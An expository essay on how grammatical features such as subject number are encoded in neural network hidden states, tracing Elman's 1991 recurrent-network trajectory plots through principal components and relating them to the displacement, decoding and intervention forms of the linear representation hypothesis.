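# Hidden-State Geometry from Elman's Trajectories to the Linear Representation Hypothesis

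## Hidden states, principal components and linear directions

A neural network's hidden state is the pattern of activity across its internal units, written as a list of numbers. As the network reads a sentence, each word leaves a new hidden state. Around 1990 Jeffrey Elman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, trained small networks on artificial English sentences and plotted how the hidden state moved from word to word. In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (1991), Elman reported that sentences with singular and plural subjects followed separate paths in these plots, and that the plots also separated different kinds of verb and levels of clause.

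Researchers who study large language models now tend to describe concepts as directions. On this view, the space of possible hidden states has one direction for "plural" and another for "French", and a network represents a concept by moving its hidden state along the corresponding direction. This general claim is called the linear representation hypothesis (LRH). Elman's plots seem to show something similar, but it is unclear whether they are evidence for the hypothesis, because a plot shows the hidden states from only one or two chosen angles and the hypothesis concerns the whole space. The word "linear" also covers several distinct claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

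A single grammatical feature, whether the subject of the main clause is singular or plural, is enough to distinguish these claims. Elman studied this feature, and English marks it on the verb (*boy chases*, *boys chase*).

### The simple recurrent network

Elman's network was a simple recurrent network (SRN), a design that comes from Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*. Besides input, hidden and output units it has a bank of context units, one for each hidden unit. After every word the network copies its hidden activations into the context units. When the next word arrives, the hidden units receive that word together with the copy of their own previous activations. If $x_t$ is the vector for word number $t$ and $h_t$ is the hidden state after that word, then

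$$h_t = \sigma(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b), \qquad y_t = g(V h_t + c).$$

The matrix $W$ holds the weights from input to hidden units, $U$ those from context to hidden units, and $V$ those from hidden to output units, while $b$ and $c$ are constant offsets. The function $\sigma$ keeps every hidden value between 0 and 1, and $g$ turns the output values into predictions. The context units start at 0.5, so every entry of $h_0$ is 0.5. Training adjusts $W$, $U$ and $V$ but leaves the copying connections fixed at 1.0. The 1991 network also had small extra layers that compressed the vectors on their way into and out of the main hidden layer, so the path from $h_t$ to the output had one more step than the equation shows.

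The network's only task was to predict the next word. Each word was entered as a string of 26 digits, with a 1 in a position unique to that word and 0s everywhere else, so *boy* was no more similar to *boys* than to *chases*. The input did not mark words as nouns or verbs, or as singular or plural. The hidden state could come to encode these distinctions only because they help with prediction. For example, a plural verb cannot follow *boy*.

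Two of Elman's test sentences are *boy who boys chase chases boy* and *boys who boys chase chase boy*. Their first words differ, but the next three, *who boys chase*, are the same. To predict *chases* next in one sentence and *chase* in the other, the network must use information about the first word that its hidden state has carried forward. Correct predictions are therefore enough to show, without a plot, that the hidden state contains the subject's number in some form. The LRH claims that this form is linear.

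Elman's 1991 network had 70 hidden units, so each hidden state is a list of 70 numbers. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with 70 axes, just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper. The hidden states for a sentence form a sequence of points, called its trajectory. Moving in a given direction in this space means raising some units and lowering others in fixed proportions. Elman called the representation distributed, meaning that he did not expect grammatical distinctions to correspond to single units.

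### Principal component analysis

Nobody can draw 70 axes, so Elman used principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method that rotates the axes so that the first few capture as much of the variation as possible.

1. Freeze the trained network's weights, run sentences through it and save the hidden state after every word, which gives $h_1, \dots, h_n$.
2. Compute the mean state $\bar h$ and subtract it from each of them.
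3. Form the covariance matrix $C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)(h_i - \bar h)^\top$. Its diagonal entries measure how much each unit varies, and its other entries measure how far two units rise and fall together.
4. Find the eigenvectors of $C$, the unit-length directions $u$ for which $Cu = \lambda u$. The number $\lambda$, the eigenvalue, equals the variance of the states along $u$. Put the eigenvectors in order, largest $\lambda$ first. These are the principal components.
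5. Project: the coordinate of state $i$ on component $k$ is $u_k \cdot (h_i - \bar h)$.

The table shows four states from an invented network with only two hidden units. Two occur just after the subject noun and two after the word *who*.

| Words so far | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0.76 | 0.68 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| boys | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| boy who | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
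| boys who | 0.24 | 0.32 | −0.3 | +0.1 |

The mean state is (0.5, 0.5). Subtracting it and averaging the products gives

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.0388 & 0.0384 \\ 0.0384 & 0.0612 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvectors are (0.6, 0.8), with eigenvalue 0.09, and (−0.8, 0.6), with eigenvalue 0.01. The first component thus accounts for 90% of the variance and the second for 10%. The last two columns of the table hold the projections. For *boys*, the state minus the mean is (0.1, 0.3), and its coordinate on the second component is −0.8 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.1.

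Neither unit alone separates singular from plural in this example, because the singular and plural cases alternate when the four states are ranked by either unit. The second component separates them perfectly, although it accounts for only a tenth of the variance. Elman found the same situation in a real network. He looked along various components and found that the second one marked the number of the main-clause subject. PCA finds directions of large variation without access to the grammar, so the person reading the plot has to supply the labels. Elman also cautioned that PCA is a linear method and may give an incomplete picture of what the network computes.

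### Features as directions

The usual account traces the LRH to word vectors. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues reported that with the word vectors a recurrent language model had learned, *king* minus *man* plus *woman* lands near *queen*. How well this arithmetic works depends on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, scored 75% on one collection of such analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

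The hypothesis owes its present popularity to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study from Anthropic and Harvard. Elhage and colleagues formulated it as the claim that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space, and split this claim into two properties. Decomposability means that a hidden state breaks down into features that one can understand independently, and linearity means that each feature has its own direction. They acknowledged that they had no satisfactory definition of "feature". They considered counting any function of the input, or only properties that humans can interpret, but leaned towards counting properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron.

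Elhage and colleagues also noted that the features themselves are almost certainly non-linear functions of the input, and that only the step from features to activations is linear. This matters for grammar because, to work out the number of the main-clause subject, a network has to pick the right noun out of a string that may contain several, and no weighted sum of the words will do that in general. The LRH allows for this because it concerns how the network stores the answer.

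The claim that networks represent features as directions does not specify how many features are represented this way. In the essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024), a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, distinguished a weak LRH, under which some or many of the features a network uses have directions, from a strong LRH, under which all or the vast majority do. Smith judged the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative. Lee and colleagues restate the two forms using "some" and "all", so a few exceptions would refute their strong form but not Smith's. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that a better title would have called the strong feature hypothesis wrong, though this criticism was aimed mainly at the version in which every direction also has a single meaning that humans can read.

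The strong form predicts that if the network uses subject number to choose its verbs, number has a direction. The weak form makes no prediction about number, because it claims only that some features have directions, and number might not be one of them. A network shown to use number but store it in some other way would refute the strong form. Researchers have reported possible counterexamples of this kind for other features, such as the position of an item in a stored sequence.

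### Displacement, decoding and intervention

The literature contains more than one formula for what it means for number to "have a direction." Let $c$ stand for everything about a point in a sentence except the number of the main-clause subject, including the words in between, the clause the network is currently reading, and the type of verb. Let $h(c, \text{sg})$ and $h(c, \text{pl})$ be the hidden states when the subject is singular and plural, respectively.

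The displacement claim is that changing the feature shifts the hidden state by the same vector in every context:

$$h(c, \text{pl}) - h(c, \text{sg}) = v \quad \text{for every } c.$$

The invented network satisfies it. The state moves by (−0.16, 0.12) both from *boy* to *boys* and from *boy who* to *boys who*. Trained networks never match this exactly, and researchers usually ask only that the differences be roughly parallel, which is the condition in *When Language Representations Interact* (2026). The claim has content only because it must hold "for every $c$". Number has two values, and a straight line always connects two points, so a single context can't test the claim. A test needs many pairs of sentences that differ only in the subject's number, with short and long gaps before the verb and different relative clauses in the gap. If the displacement from *boy* to *boys* were nearly perpendicular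 to the one from *boy who dogs chase* to *boys who dogs chase*, number would have no constant displacement, even though the network might predict every verb correctly.

Under the decoding claim, one linear function of the hidden state reads off the feature in every context. There is a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ such that

$$w \cdot h + b > 0 \ \text{ if the subject is plural}, \qquad w \cdot h + b < 0 \ \text{ if it is singular}.$$

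Researchers find $w$ and $b$ by training a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts the feature from hidden states. With $w = (-0.8, 0.6)$ and $b = 0.1$, the probe's output in the invented network is +0.1 for both plural states and −0.1 for both singular ones. If the claim is true, a probe trained on some sentence types will also work on types absent from its training data. The claim fails if a non-linear classifier can predict the feature in all contexts from the same states but no single linear probe can.

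Neither of these claims implies the other, though they are easy to confuse. If the state for *boys who* moves from (0.24, 0.32) to (0.30, 0.40) and the rest of the table stays the same, the probe's output for it is still exactly +0.1, so decoding remains perfect. But the displacement after *who* becomes (−0.10, 0.20), which no longer matches the displacement after the noun. Conversely, all four states could lie on one line, with *boy* at a point $p$, *boys* at $p + v$, *boy who* at $p + 1.5v$ and *boys who* at $p + 2.5v$. Number then shifts the state by exactly $v$ in both contexts, but no linear readout can separate singular from plural because they alternate along the line.

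Even where both claims hold, the displacement $v$ and the probe $w$ are different kinds of object, as *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains. Suppose we record unit 1 on a finer scale that doubles its values. The displacement (−0.16, 0.12) becomes (−0.32, 0.12). The probe's first weight must be halved to give the same answers, so (−0.8, 0.6) becomes (−0.4, 0.6). The two vectors are no longer parallel, although the network has not changed. In general, if a matrix $A$ transforms the states, displacements become $Av$ and probe weights become $A^{-\top}w$. Identifying $v$ with $w$ therefore requires choosing an inner product, which defines lengths and angles in the space. PCA depends on the same choice, because "largest variance" has no meaning without a scale, but the difference between two average states does not.

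The intervention claim concerns behaviour. Moving the hidden state along one direction should change the network's output as a change of the feature would:

$$P(\text{next word} \mid h(c,\text{sg}) + \alpha v) \approx P(\text{next word} \mid h(c,\text{pl})),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. Stop the network after *boy who boys chase*, add the vector, and the expectation should swing from *chases* to *chase*. Other expectations should stay put: the network should still await a verb, and should still treat verbs that need an object differently from verbs that cannot take one. If the verb does not change, the direction is not the one the network uses. If the verb changes and the rest of the prediction falls apart with it, the vector has moved more than number.

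In an SRN, the displacement and intervention claims are unusually closely connected, because everything the network does after a given word depends on its current hidden state and the words still to come. If displacement held exactly, adding $v$ to the singular state would produce the plural state itself, and the right behaviour would follow. If displacement is only approximate, the right behaviour is not guaranteed, since the small remaining difference may or may not affect the output. Some evidence on how approximate it can be comes from Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (University of Tübingen, 2025), which examined 36 behaviours of the language model Llama 2-7B-Chat. For each behaviour, Braun took the differences between pairs of activations and added a vector learned from them to the model's states as it ran. The more closely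 the differences agreed in direction, the more reliably adding the vector changed the behaviour. This is a correlation across behaviours in one model, but it is what one would expect from the geometry.

A probe can recover information from a hidden state even if that information plays no part in the prediction. This was probably the case in Elman's network, whose states differed between successive relative clauses in a sentence even though the next word did not depend on the difference.

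### A proposal to unify the three claims

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, tried to work out how such claims relate. They distinguished subspace, measurement and intervention versions of linearity, and noted in their workshop slides that it was unclear how these versions relate or which is the right one to use. Their measurement version is the decoding claim, and their intervention version matches the intervention claim above. The subspace version is a displacement claim about word vectors, under which the arrow from *chases* to *chase* should be parallel to the arrow from *sees* to *see*.

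Their analysis applies to the last layer of a language model. There the probability of the next word $y$ after a text $x$ depends on a state vector $\lambda(x)$ and an output vector $\gamma(y)$ for each word in the vocabulary:

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y)\big).$$

Divide the probability of *chase* by that of *chases*, take the logarithm, and the shared terms cancel:

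$$\log \frac{P(\textit{chase} \mid x)}{P(\textit{chases} \mid x)} = \lambda(x) \cdot \big(\gamma(\textit{chase}) - \gamma(\textit{chases})\big).$$

The difference between two output vectors therefore works as a linear probe on the state, which connects the subspace version with measurement. Intervention needs a vector $\bar\lambda$ that, when added to the state, raises the probe's value and leaves other contrasts unchanged. To find it, Park and colleagues propose the causal inner product, which makes causally separable concepts perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if one can vary freely without affecting the other, as number and verb type can. Park and colleagues estimate this inner product as $\langle a, b \rangle = a^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} b$, where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. If $\bar\gamma$ is the shared direction of the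 word differences, the vector to add is $\bar\lambda = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma$. This is one way to make the choice that Yao and colleagues insist on. In tests on word pairs, Park and colleagues found that the differences between words paired for one concept were more parallel to the common direction than the differences between randomly paired words.

This unification has limits. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that the method covers only two-valued concepts whose contrast can be marked by a pair of single words, and that one pair can mark several concepts at once. Subject number meets the first condition, but its word pairs are ambiguous because *chase* in ordinary English is also the infinitive. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts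 in Large Language Models*, extended the approach to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a word names an animal. Lee and colleagues also object that perpendicularity between separable concepts is weak evidence, since random vectors in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. They add that the proofs hold only for the final layer, whereas experimenters mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Elman's network had a compressing layer between its hidden layer and the output, so the theory would need further argument to apply to that hidden layer.

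### States as sums of features

Elhage and colleagues have a more ambitious picture, in which the entire hidden state is a sum. In the notation of Yao and colleagues,

$$h = b + x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots + x_m W_m,$$

where $W_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $x_i$ is the strength with which that feature is present. One term would belong to subject number, others to verb type, to clause level, to the word just read. Change $x_{\text{number}}$ from 0 to 1, hold the others fixed, and the state moves by $W_{\text{number}}$ wherever the network is in the sentence. The additive form thus implies the displacement claim for number and for every other feature in the sum. It rules out interactions: if the shift for number grew or turned inside a relative clause, the sum would need an extra term for "plural subject, inside a relative clause". One can always add such terms, and a long enough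 list of features will fit nearly anything. Elhage and colleagues concede the point when they note that linearity depends on what one considers the features to be. The additive form is open to refutation only after someone has written down the list.

A sum of directions also does not guarantee that a probe can read each one. Taking the dot product of the state with $W_i$ gives

$$W_i \cdot (h - b) = x_i \lVert W_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} x_j\, W_i \cdot W_j,$$

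and the last sum is interference from the other features. It vanishes if all the directions are perpendicular. It cannot vanish for every feature if there are more features than dimensions, an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues call superposition. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, accordingly treat the LRH as two claims. Linear representation means that the network embeds features linearly in its activations, and linear accessibility means that a linear decoder can recover them. Classical results on compressed sensing, the recovery of signals from few measurements, show how far the two can diverge. If at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once, a number of units proportional to $k \log(m/k)$ is enough to store them all, provided that the decoder may be non-linear.

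A linear feature can need more than the single direction used so far, in which case $W_i$ is a set of $k$ directions and $x_i$ a list of $k$ numbers. English number has two values, so one direction is enough. Some languages also have a dual, for exactly two things, and the average states for singular, dual and plural might form a triangle. Locating a state in the triangle would then take two directions, so the feature would occupy a plane. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) uses verbal number as an example of the general version, the linear subspace hypothesis, which holds that all the information about a concept lies in a linear subspace of the representation space. This is stricter than the decoding claim, because it would be false if any classifier, even a nonlinear one, could still recover the verb's number after removing the hidden states' components in that subspace.

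Researchers disagree about whether such features support the LRH. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which spans a plane rather than a single direction. Yao and colleagues regard this as compatible with linearity because the feature occupies a linear subspace, while Lee and colleagues list it as a counterexample. Both groups agree on the geometry but differ on how broadly to define "linear".

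### When the hypothesis is testable

Such disagreements are common in a literature that has grown very fast. Lee and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers that use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" and found 2 new ones in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. The earliest use they found is in a 1976 cognitive science paper on whether people arrange quantities along an imaginary number line. The count omits a good deal of related work that does not invoke the hypothesis, including a well-known 2019 study in which Hewitt and Manning recovered distances in syntactic trees with a linear probe. It would also omit any work from Elman's time for the same reason.

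Many of the papers assume the LRH without testing it, to justify linear tools such as probes. Lee and colleagues object that this justification often comes from a different layer or feature than the one under study. They also doubt that the weak LRH is a scientific hypothesis, since it claims only that some features are represented linearly, and finding a non-linear feature cannot refute that. Supporting evidence does not accumulate well either, because a result for gender in one model need not hold for number, or for gender in a later model.

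Their solution is to attach every claim to a model, a location inside it, a feature and a dataset. They illustrate the need with a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes did poorly, at 62 to 75%, when they had to classify a disc as black or white. They reached 99% when the classes were "mine" and "yours". A change in the definition of the feature turned an apparent counterexample into a success. Once all four items are fixed, the feature is linearly represented if some $W$ and $b$ satisfy

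$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(W h(x) + b,\ f(x))\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $h(x)$ is the state at the chosen location, $f(x)$ is the true value of the feature, $\ell$ is a measure of error, $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance that the researcher states in advance. Lee and colleagues call this a claim about the formation of a representation. They distinguish it from claims about the use of that representation, which require an intervention that changes the output in the corresponding way.

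Most people care about the LRH because they hope it is true of neural networks in general, but a claim this precise covers only one layer of one model on one dataset. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they list, among the open problems, why linear representations appear for some combinations of layer, model and dataset and not for others.

In Elman's case, the model is the 1991 SRN, the location is its 70-unit hidden layer, and the feature is the number of the main-clause subject. The test data must cover only the words from the subject up to the word before the main verb. Elman found that the difference between singular and plural sentences disappeared after the main verb, when it was no longer needed. A probe tested on every word would therefore fail at the ends of sentences, but that failure would not show how the network stores number before the verb. The test data must also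 include relative clauses inside relative clauses, because a direction that works across one clause could still fail across two.

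## What Elman's trajectory plots showed

Elman designed the 1991 experiment to answer a philosophical objection from Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued in 1988 that activity spread over many units cannot systematically represent the structure of a sentence, such as which noun belongs with which verb. An earlier network of Elman's had learned to group words into nouns and verbs, but he had trained it only on sentences of two or three words, with no clauses inside clauses, so it did not answer the objection. For the new network, he wrote a small grammar in which the next word often depends on a much earlier word.

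### The artificial language

Every sentence consists of a noun phrase, a verb phrase and a full stop. The noun phrase is either a name or a common noun, and a common noun may have a relative clause. The verb phrase is a verb, with or without an object. Relative clauses begin with *who*, and the noun they modify can be the clause's subject, as in *dog who chases cat*, or its object, as in *dog who cat chases*. A common noun inside a relative clause may have its own relative clause, so clauses can nest without limit. In the sentence *Boys who girls who dogs chase see hear*, the dogs chase the girls, the girls see the boys, and the boys hear.

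The vocabulary consists of *boy*, *girl*, *cat* and *dog* with their plurals, the names *John* and *Mary*, six verbs in singular and plural forms, *who*, and the full stop. That makes 24 items, although Elman gives the total as 23. Verbs agree in number with their subjects. *Chase* and *feed* require an object, *see* and *hear* can take one, and *walk* and *live* cannot.

Relative clauses complicate both rules. In *dog who cat chases sees girl*, no noun may follow *chases*, because its object, *dog*, has already appeared. In *dog who boys feed sees girl*, *dog* agrees with the second verb, *sees*, and *boys* agrees with the first, *feed*. A network that had learned only to match the first noun with the first verb would get this sentence wrong.

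### Training and prediction

All the plots come from one network, which had 70 hidden units with compressing layers before and after them. In pilot work, it could not learn the task when trained on the full range of sentences from the start, so Elman trained it in four phases, each with five passes through 10,000 sentences. The share of sentences with relative clauses was zero in the first phase, then 25, 50 and 75%. Mean sentence length rose from about 3.5 words to 6.0, counting the full stop, and no sentence had more than 16. Elman thought the early phases had usefully constrained later learning.

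He then froze the weights and tested the network on new sentences from the generator used in the last training phase. Several words can usually come next, so he compared the network's outputs with the probability of each possible next word given the sentence so far. The mean cosine of the angle between the output and probability vectors was 0.852. A cosine of 1 would mean that the outputs were exactly proportional to the probabilities, while a network that put all its activation on one of two equally likely words would score 0.71. The standard deviation was 0.259, and since no cosine can exceed 1, a spread this large means that some predictions were much worse than average.

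Elman also checked the network's predictions for individual constructions. After *boy*, the active outputs were *who* and the singular verbs of all three classes. The network predicted a full stop after *boy lives*, a noun after *boy chases*, and either one after *boy sees*. The sentence *boys who Mary chases feed cats* was a harder test. After *boys who Mary*, the network favoured verbs that require an object. After *chases*, it correctly predicted a verb rather than a noun, since the object, *boys*, had already appeared. Elman took such successes as good initial evidence that the hidden states had abstract structure, and then looked for that structure.

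### From cluster diagrams to trajectories

In 1990 Elman had examined hidden states by hierarchical clustering, which joins the most similar states step by step into a tree. The network he used had 150 hidden units and a vocabulary of 29 words. He averaged the hidden states for each word over all its occurrences and clustered the averages. Nouns and verbs fell on separate main branches. Verbs divided according to whether they took an object, and nouns divided into animate and inanimate, with finer groups for people, large animals, food and breakable things.

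Tony Plate pointed out to Elman that words of one category occur after similar words, so their average states could resemble each other even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman therefore also clustered more than 27,000 individual states, and found that no occurrence of a word fell on another word's branch.

A tree of this kind records which states are similar but loses the order in which the network passes through them. Elman considered this a serious gap, because a state can matter for where the network can go next as well as for what it resembles. In *the boy broke the window* and *the window broke*, *window* is the same noun in two roles, distinguished by its place in the sentence. He also noted that a tree gives only an indirect picture of the space. It has no axes, so it can show that plural nouns resemble each other but not that plurality has a direction. Elman used trajectory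 plots to address both problems, and these plots are also the reason people now read his work with the LRH in mind.

### The test sentences and the choice of axes

Elman ran PCA on the hidden states from the training set, then plotted the paths of a few test sentences along selected components. The table uses his numbering.

| Feature | Test sentences | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Number of the main subject | plural 8a *boys hear boys* and singular 8b *boy hears boys*; with a relative clause, singular 8c *boy who boys chase chases boy* and plural 8d *boys who boys chase chase boy* | 2, against word position |
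| Verb class and role of nouns | 9a *boy walks*; 9b *boy sees boy*; 9c *boy chases boy* | 1 and 3 |
| Noun or verb | none given | 4, without a plot |
| Embedding | 10a *boy chases boy*; 10b *boy chases boy who chases boy*; 10c *boy who chases boy chases boy*; 10d *boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy* | 1 and 11 |

The published trajectories cover ten different sentences, since 9c and 10a are the same. Every noun in them is *boy* or *boys*. Sentences 8a, 8b and 10a were in the training data, while 8c, 8d and 10b to 10d were not.

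Elman chose the axes for his plots by inspecting the trajectories. He wrote that the role of component 2 became apparent when he examined them along various dimensions, and he gave no separate reason for choosing components 1, 3 and 11. He generally advised starting with the components that have the largest eigenvalues, but component 11 is well down that list. The plot of components 1 and 11 shows one of the 2,415 possible pairs of the 70 components. He graphed all 70 eigenvalues but didn't state in the text how much of the variance any of the chosen components accounts for.

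### Subject number on component 2

Sentences 8a and 8b differ in the number of the subject and therefore in the form of the verb. Elman plotted their paths together, with word position on the horizontal axis and component 2 on the vertical. The paths had a similar shape, but they were slightly apart after the first noun and came together after the verb.

This pair puts no demand on memory, because the verb follows its subject directly. In 8c and 8d the words *who boys chase* intervene. The gap between the singular and the plural path lasted through all three of these words and closed at the main verb. If $u_2$ is the second component, the plotted gap after word $t$ is

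$$g_t = u_2 \cdot \big(h_t^{\text{pl}} - h_t^{\text{sg}}\big).$$

The difference on this axis stayed away from zero for the first four words and fell to about zero at the fifth. The network kept the difference for as long as the grammar required it.

The paths meet at the fifth word, even though the inputs there still differ in number (*chases* in one sentence, *chase* in the other). Component 2 therefore does not simply register the number of the word the network has just read. Elman attributed the convergence to the task, since in this grammar nothing after the main verb depends on the subject's number.

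The plot suggests displacement more strongly than it suggests the other linear claims. If a change from singular to plural added the same vector at every word, the two paths would have similar shapes, with one above the other, as they do in the plot. The plot supports decoding less than it appears to, because a linear readout must use one threshold in every context and both paths also move up and down from word to word. If those movements are larger than the gap between the paths, no single threshold on component 2 separates singular from plural, and a readout would have to use other directions to cancel them. Even a steady gap does not establish displacement, because $g_t$ is only one of the 70 coordinates of the difference between the hidden states.

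The evidence from the four sentences is also narrower than it might seem. A hidden state depends only on the words so far and the state before them, so if the network starts from the same context, it is in the same state after *boys* in 8a as after *boys* in 8d. In that case, the four sentences supply four distinct singular–plural pairs of states before the main verb: after the noun, after *who*, after *who boys* and after *who boys chase*. All four pairs come from the same contrast between *boy* and *boys*.

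Sentences 8c and 8d also share a plural embedded subject. After *boy who boys*, the network must track two grammatical numbers, plural for the next verb and singular for the main verb after it. Component 2 might encode only the main subject's number, or it might encode a sum of the two, in which case *boy who boys* and *boys who boy* could land at the same height. The difference between 8c and 8d would look the same either way, because the embedded subject's contribution cancels out. A full test would need four sentences, crossing singular and plural main subjects with singular and plural embedded ones, and Elman plotted only two of them. The network handled *boys who Mary chases feed cats*, where the two subjects differ in number, so its hidden states must distinguish the two numbers somehow, but the plots don't show whether they do so along component 2.

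### Verb classes and noun roles

The second plot follows 9a to 9c in the plane of components 1 and 3. Elman observed that subject nouns lay in the upper right and object nouns below them, although the noun was *boy* each time. The three verbs also lay apart, which he described as "a systematic displacement" in the plane. In *Language as a dynamical system* (1995), a book chapter that reuses the 1991 plots, Elman specified that the verbs are spread from upper left to lower right, and that their position along an axis cutting across components 1 and 3 encodes whether they take an object.

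This is close to the modern idea of a feature direction, and in one respect closer than the number plot, because the axis aligns with neither a hidden unit nor a principal component. Elman used PCA to find the plane, then found the direction within it by knowing which verb was which.

However, the plot contains only one verb from each class. The network is in the same state after *boy* in all three sentences, so the states after the verb differ only because the verbs are different words. Even an untrained network would usually put three different words at three different points. To show that the network grouped verbs by class, the plot would need more verbs, with *feeds* near *chases*, *hears* near *sees*, and *lives* near *walks*. The 1990 tree did group several verbs by whether they took objects, but it came from a different network and gave no directions. The 1991 network's predictions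 after *lives*, *sees* and *chases* show that it had learned the classes, but not that it arranged them along a line.

The shift between subject and object nouns has a similar limitation. It suggests a displacement claim for grammatical role, with a single vector leading from subject to object, but in this plot it can be measured only for *boy*. Role is also confounded with position, because the subject is always the first word and the object always the third.

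Elman mentioned in passing that component 4 encodes the distinction between nouns and verbs, regardless of whether the noun is a subject or an object. This amounts to a decoding claim, since it implies that a threshold on that one coordinate would separate nouns from verbs. He published no plot or list of sentences for it, so his report is the only evidence.

### Embedded clauses on components 1 and 11

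The last set of plots concerns clause structure. In the simple sentence 10a, the subject noun lay in the lower left of the plane of components 1 and 11, the verb above it and to the left, and the object near the upper middle. The main clauses of the other three sentences followed the same path, as did each relative clause, but shifted to the left and slightly downward. Elman reported this pattern for all sentences with the same grammatical form, a generalisation he did not make explicitly for the other plots.

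If the shift were the same for every word of the clause, embedding would satisfy a displacement claim:

$$h(\text{word}, \text{embedded}) \approx h(\text{word}, \text{main clause}) + v.$$

The plot is better evidence for this kind of claim than the number plot, because the shift applies to a whole figure rather than a single contrast. But in Elman's description, the relative clause lay closer to the noun it modified, so its exact position depended on whether that noun was the subject or the object. A constant $v$ would put the clause in the same place in both cases. Adding a second feature for which noun the clause modifies could restore the sum, but that feature would need its own test.

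In sentence 10b the relative clause comes at the end, so the shift might reflect only how many words the network has read. In 10c the relative clause comes in the middle, and the path then returns to the main-clause figure for *chases boy*. The shift therefore depends on the embedding, not just on the number of words read. The second level of embedding has no such control, because its only example is 10d, where the most deeply embedded clause is also the last.

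In Figure 10d, the path for the second relative clause repeated the shape of the first but was displaced further, and Elman concluded that displacement gives the network a systematic way to encode embedding depth. In 1995 he described the paths of sentences with several embeddings as looking "somewhat as spirals", which is less consistent with equal steps along a straight line. The two embedded levels in Figure 10d are too few to show whether each level adds a fixed step or the steps shrink so that the displacement approaches a limit.

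Elman reported that the representation degraded after about three levels of embedding. He attributed this to the limited precision with which the network can hold a state, which depends on the number of hidden units and on numerical accuracy. The training data may also have contributed, since sentences averaged six words even in the last phase and few can have nested that deeply. He gave no error rates by depth, but he noted that the effect of this loss depends on the type of sentence. In centre-embedded sentences, where a clause interrupts the one around it, the network has to use the earlier subject again, so its predictions get worse when depth is blurred. In sentences like 10d, which add each clause at the end, later words don't depend on depth.

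The network nevertheless gave the two relative clauses of 10d different positions. Elman compared this with a result of David Servan-Schreiber, Axel Cleeremans and James McClelland, who had trained SRNs on sequences from a finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states. Their networks developed hidden states that matched the automaton's, but also kept unnecessary traces of the route to each state. So a visible difference between two paths in Elman's plots need not help the network predict. For subject number, the timing is some evidence that the difference does help, since the gap closes just when the information stops being useful.

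Component 1 appears in both this plot and the plot of verb classes. Verb class, noun role and embedding all move the state along it to some extent, so component 1 is not specific to any one of them.

### Elman's interpretation of the plots

Elman cautioned that PCA is linear, while the next level of the network may combine the components non-linearly. The units above the hidden layer take weighted sums of its activations and then squash the results. To predict *chases* after *boy who boys chase*, the network must combine two facts, that the main subject is singular and that the relative clause is over. Either fact alone would lead to wrong predictions. Even if each fact had a clear axis, the plots would not show how the network combines them.

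The caveat concerns what the network does with the components, not whether grammatical features have directions. Elman thought it reasonable to suppose that the space has dimensions of variation that cut across the hidden units, and he used PCA to try to identify them. He did not test this assumption, for instance by comparing a linear account of subject number with a non-linear one.

Elman preferred to think of words as cues that guide the network from one grammatical state to another. On the conventional view, he wrote, a listener retrieves each word from a mental dictionary and builds it into a larger structure. But the SRN has no representation of a word in isolation, because the state after a word also reflects the states before it. He compared words to the numbers of a combination lock. Each number advances the lock, its effect depends on the numbers before it, and the open lock reflects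 the whole sequence even though it contains none of the numbers.

Elman's picture of the hidden state as the result of a history is hard to square with the additive form of the LRH, in which the state is a sum of features that are all present at once. The two can be reconciled, since a state that results from a history may also decompose into a sum, but Elman was not arguing for the additive form. He stressed that the network behaved regularly because it responded to abstractly defined contexts, not because it ignored context, whereas a constant displacement is a component of the state that does not vary with context.

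### Language as a dynamical system

By 1995 the interpretation had become a general theory. Elman now proposed that the mental lexicon consists of regions in a state space and that grammatical rules consist of the dynamics that make some movements between regions easy and others hard. Following Janet Wiles and Anthony Bloesch, he described words as operators and not operands, that is, as things that act on the network's state and not as things that the network acts on. In the notation of the SRN, each word $w$ defines a function

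$$f_w(h) = \sigma(W x_w + U h + b),$$

and reading a sentence means applying these functions one after another:

$$h_n = f_{w_n}\big(\dots f_{w_2}(f_{w_1}(h_0))\dots\big).$$

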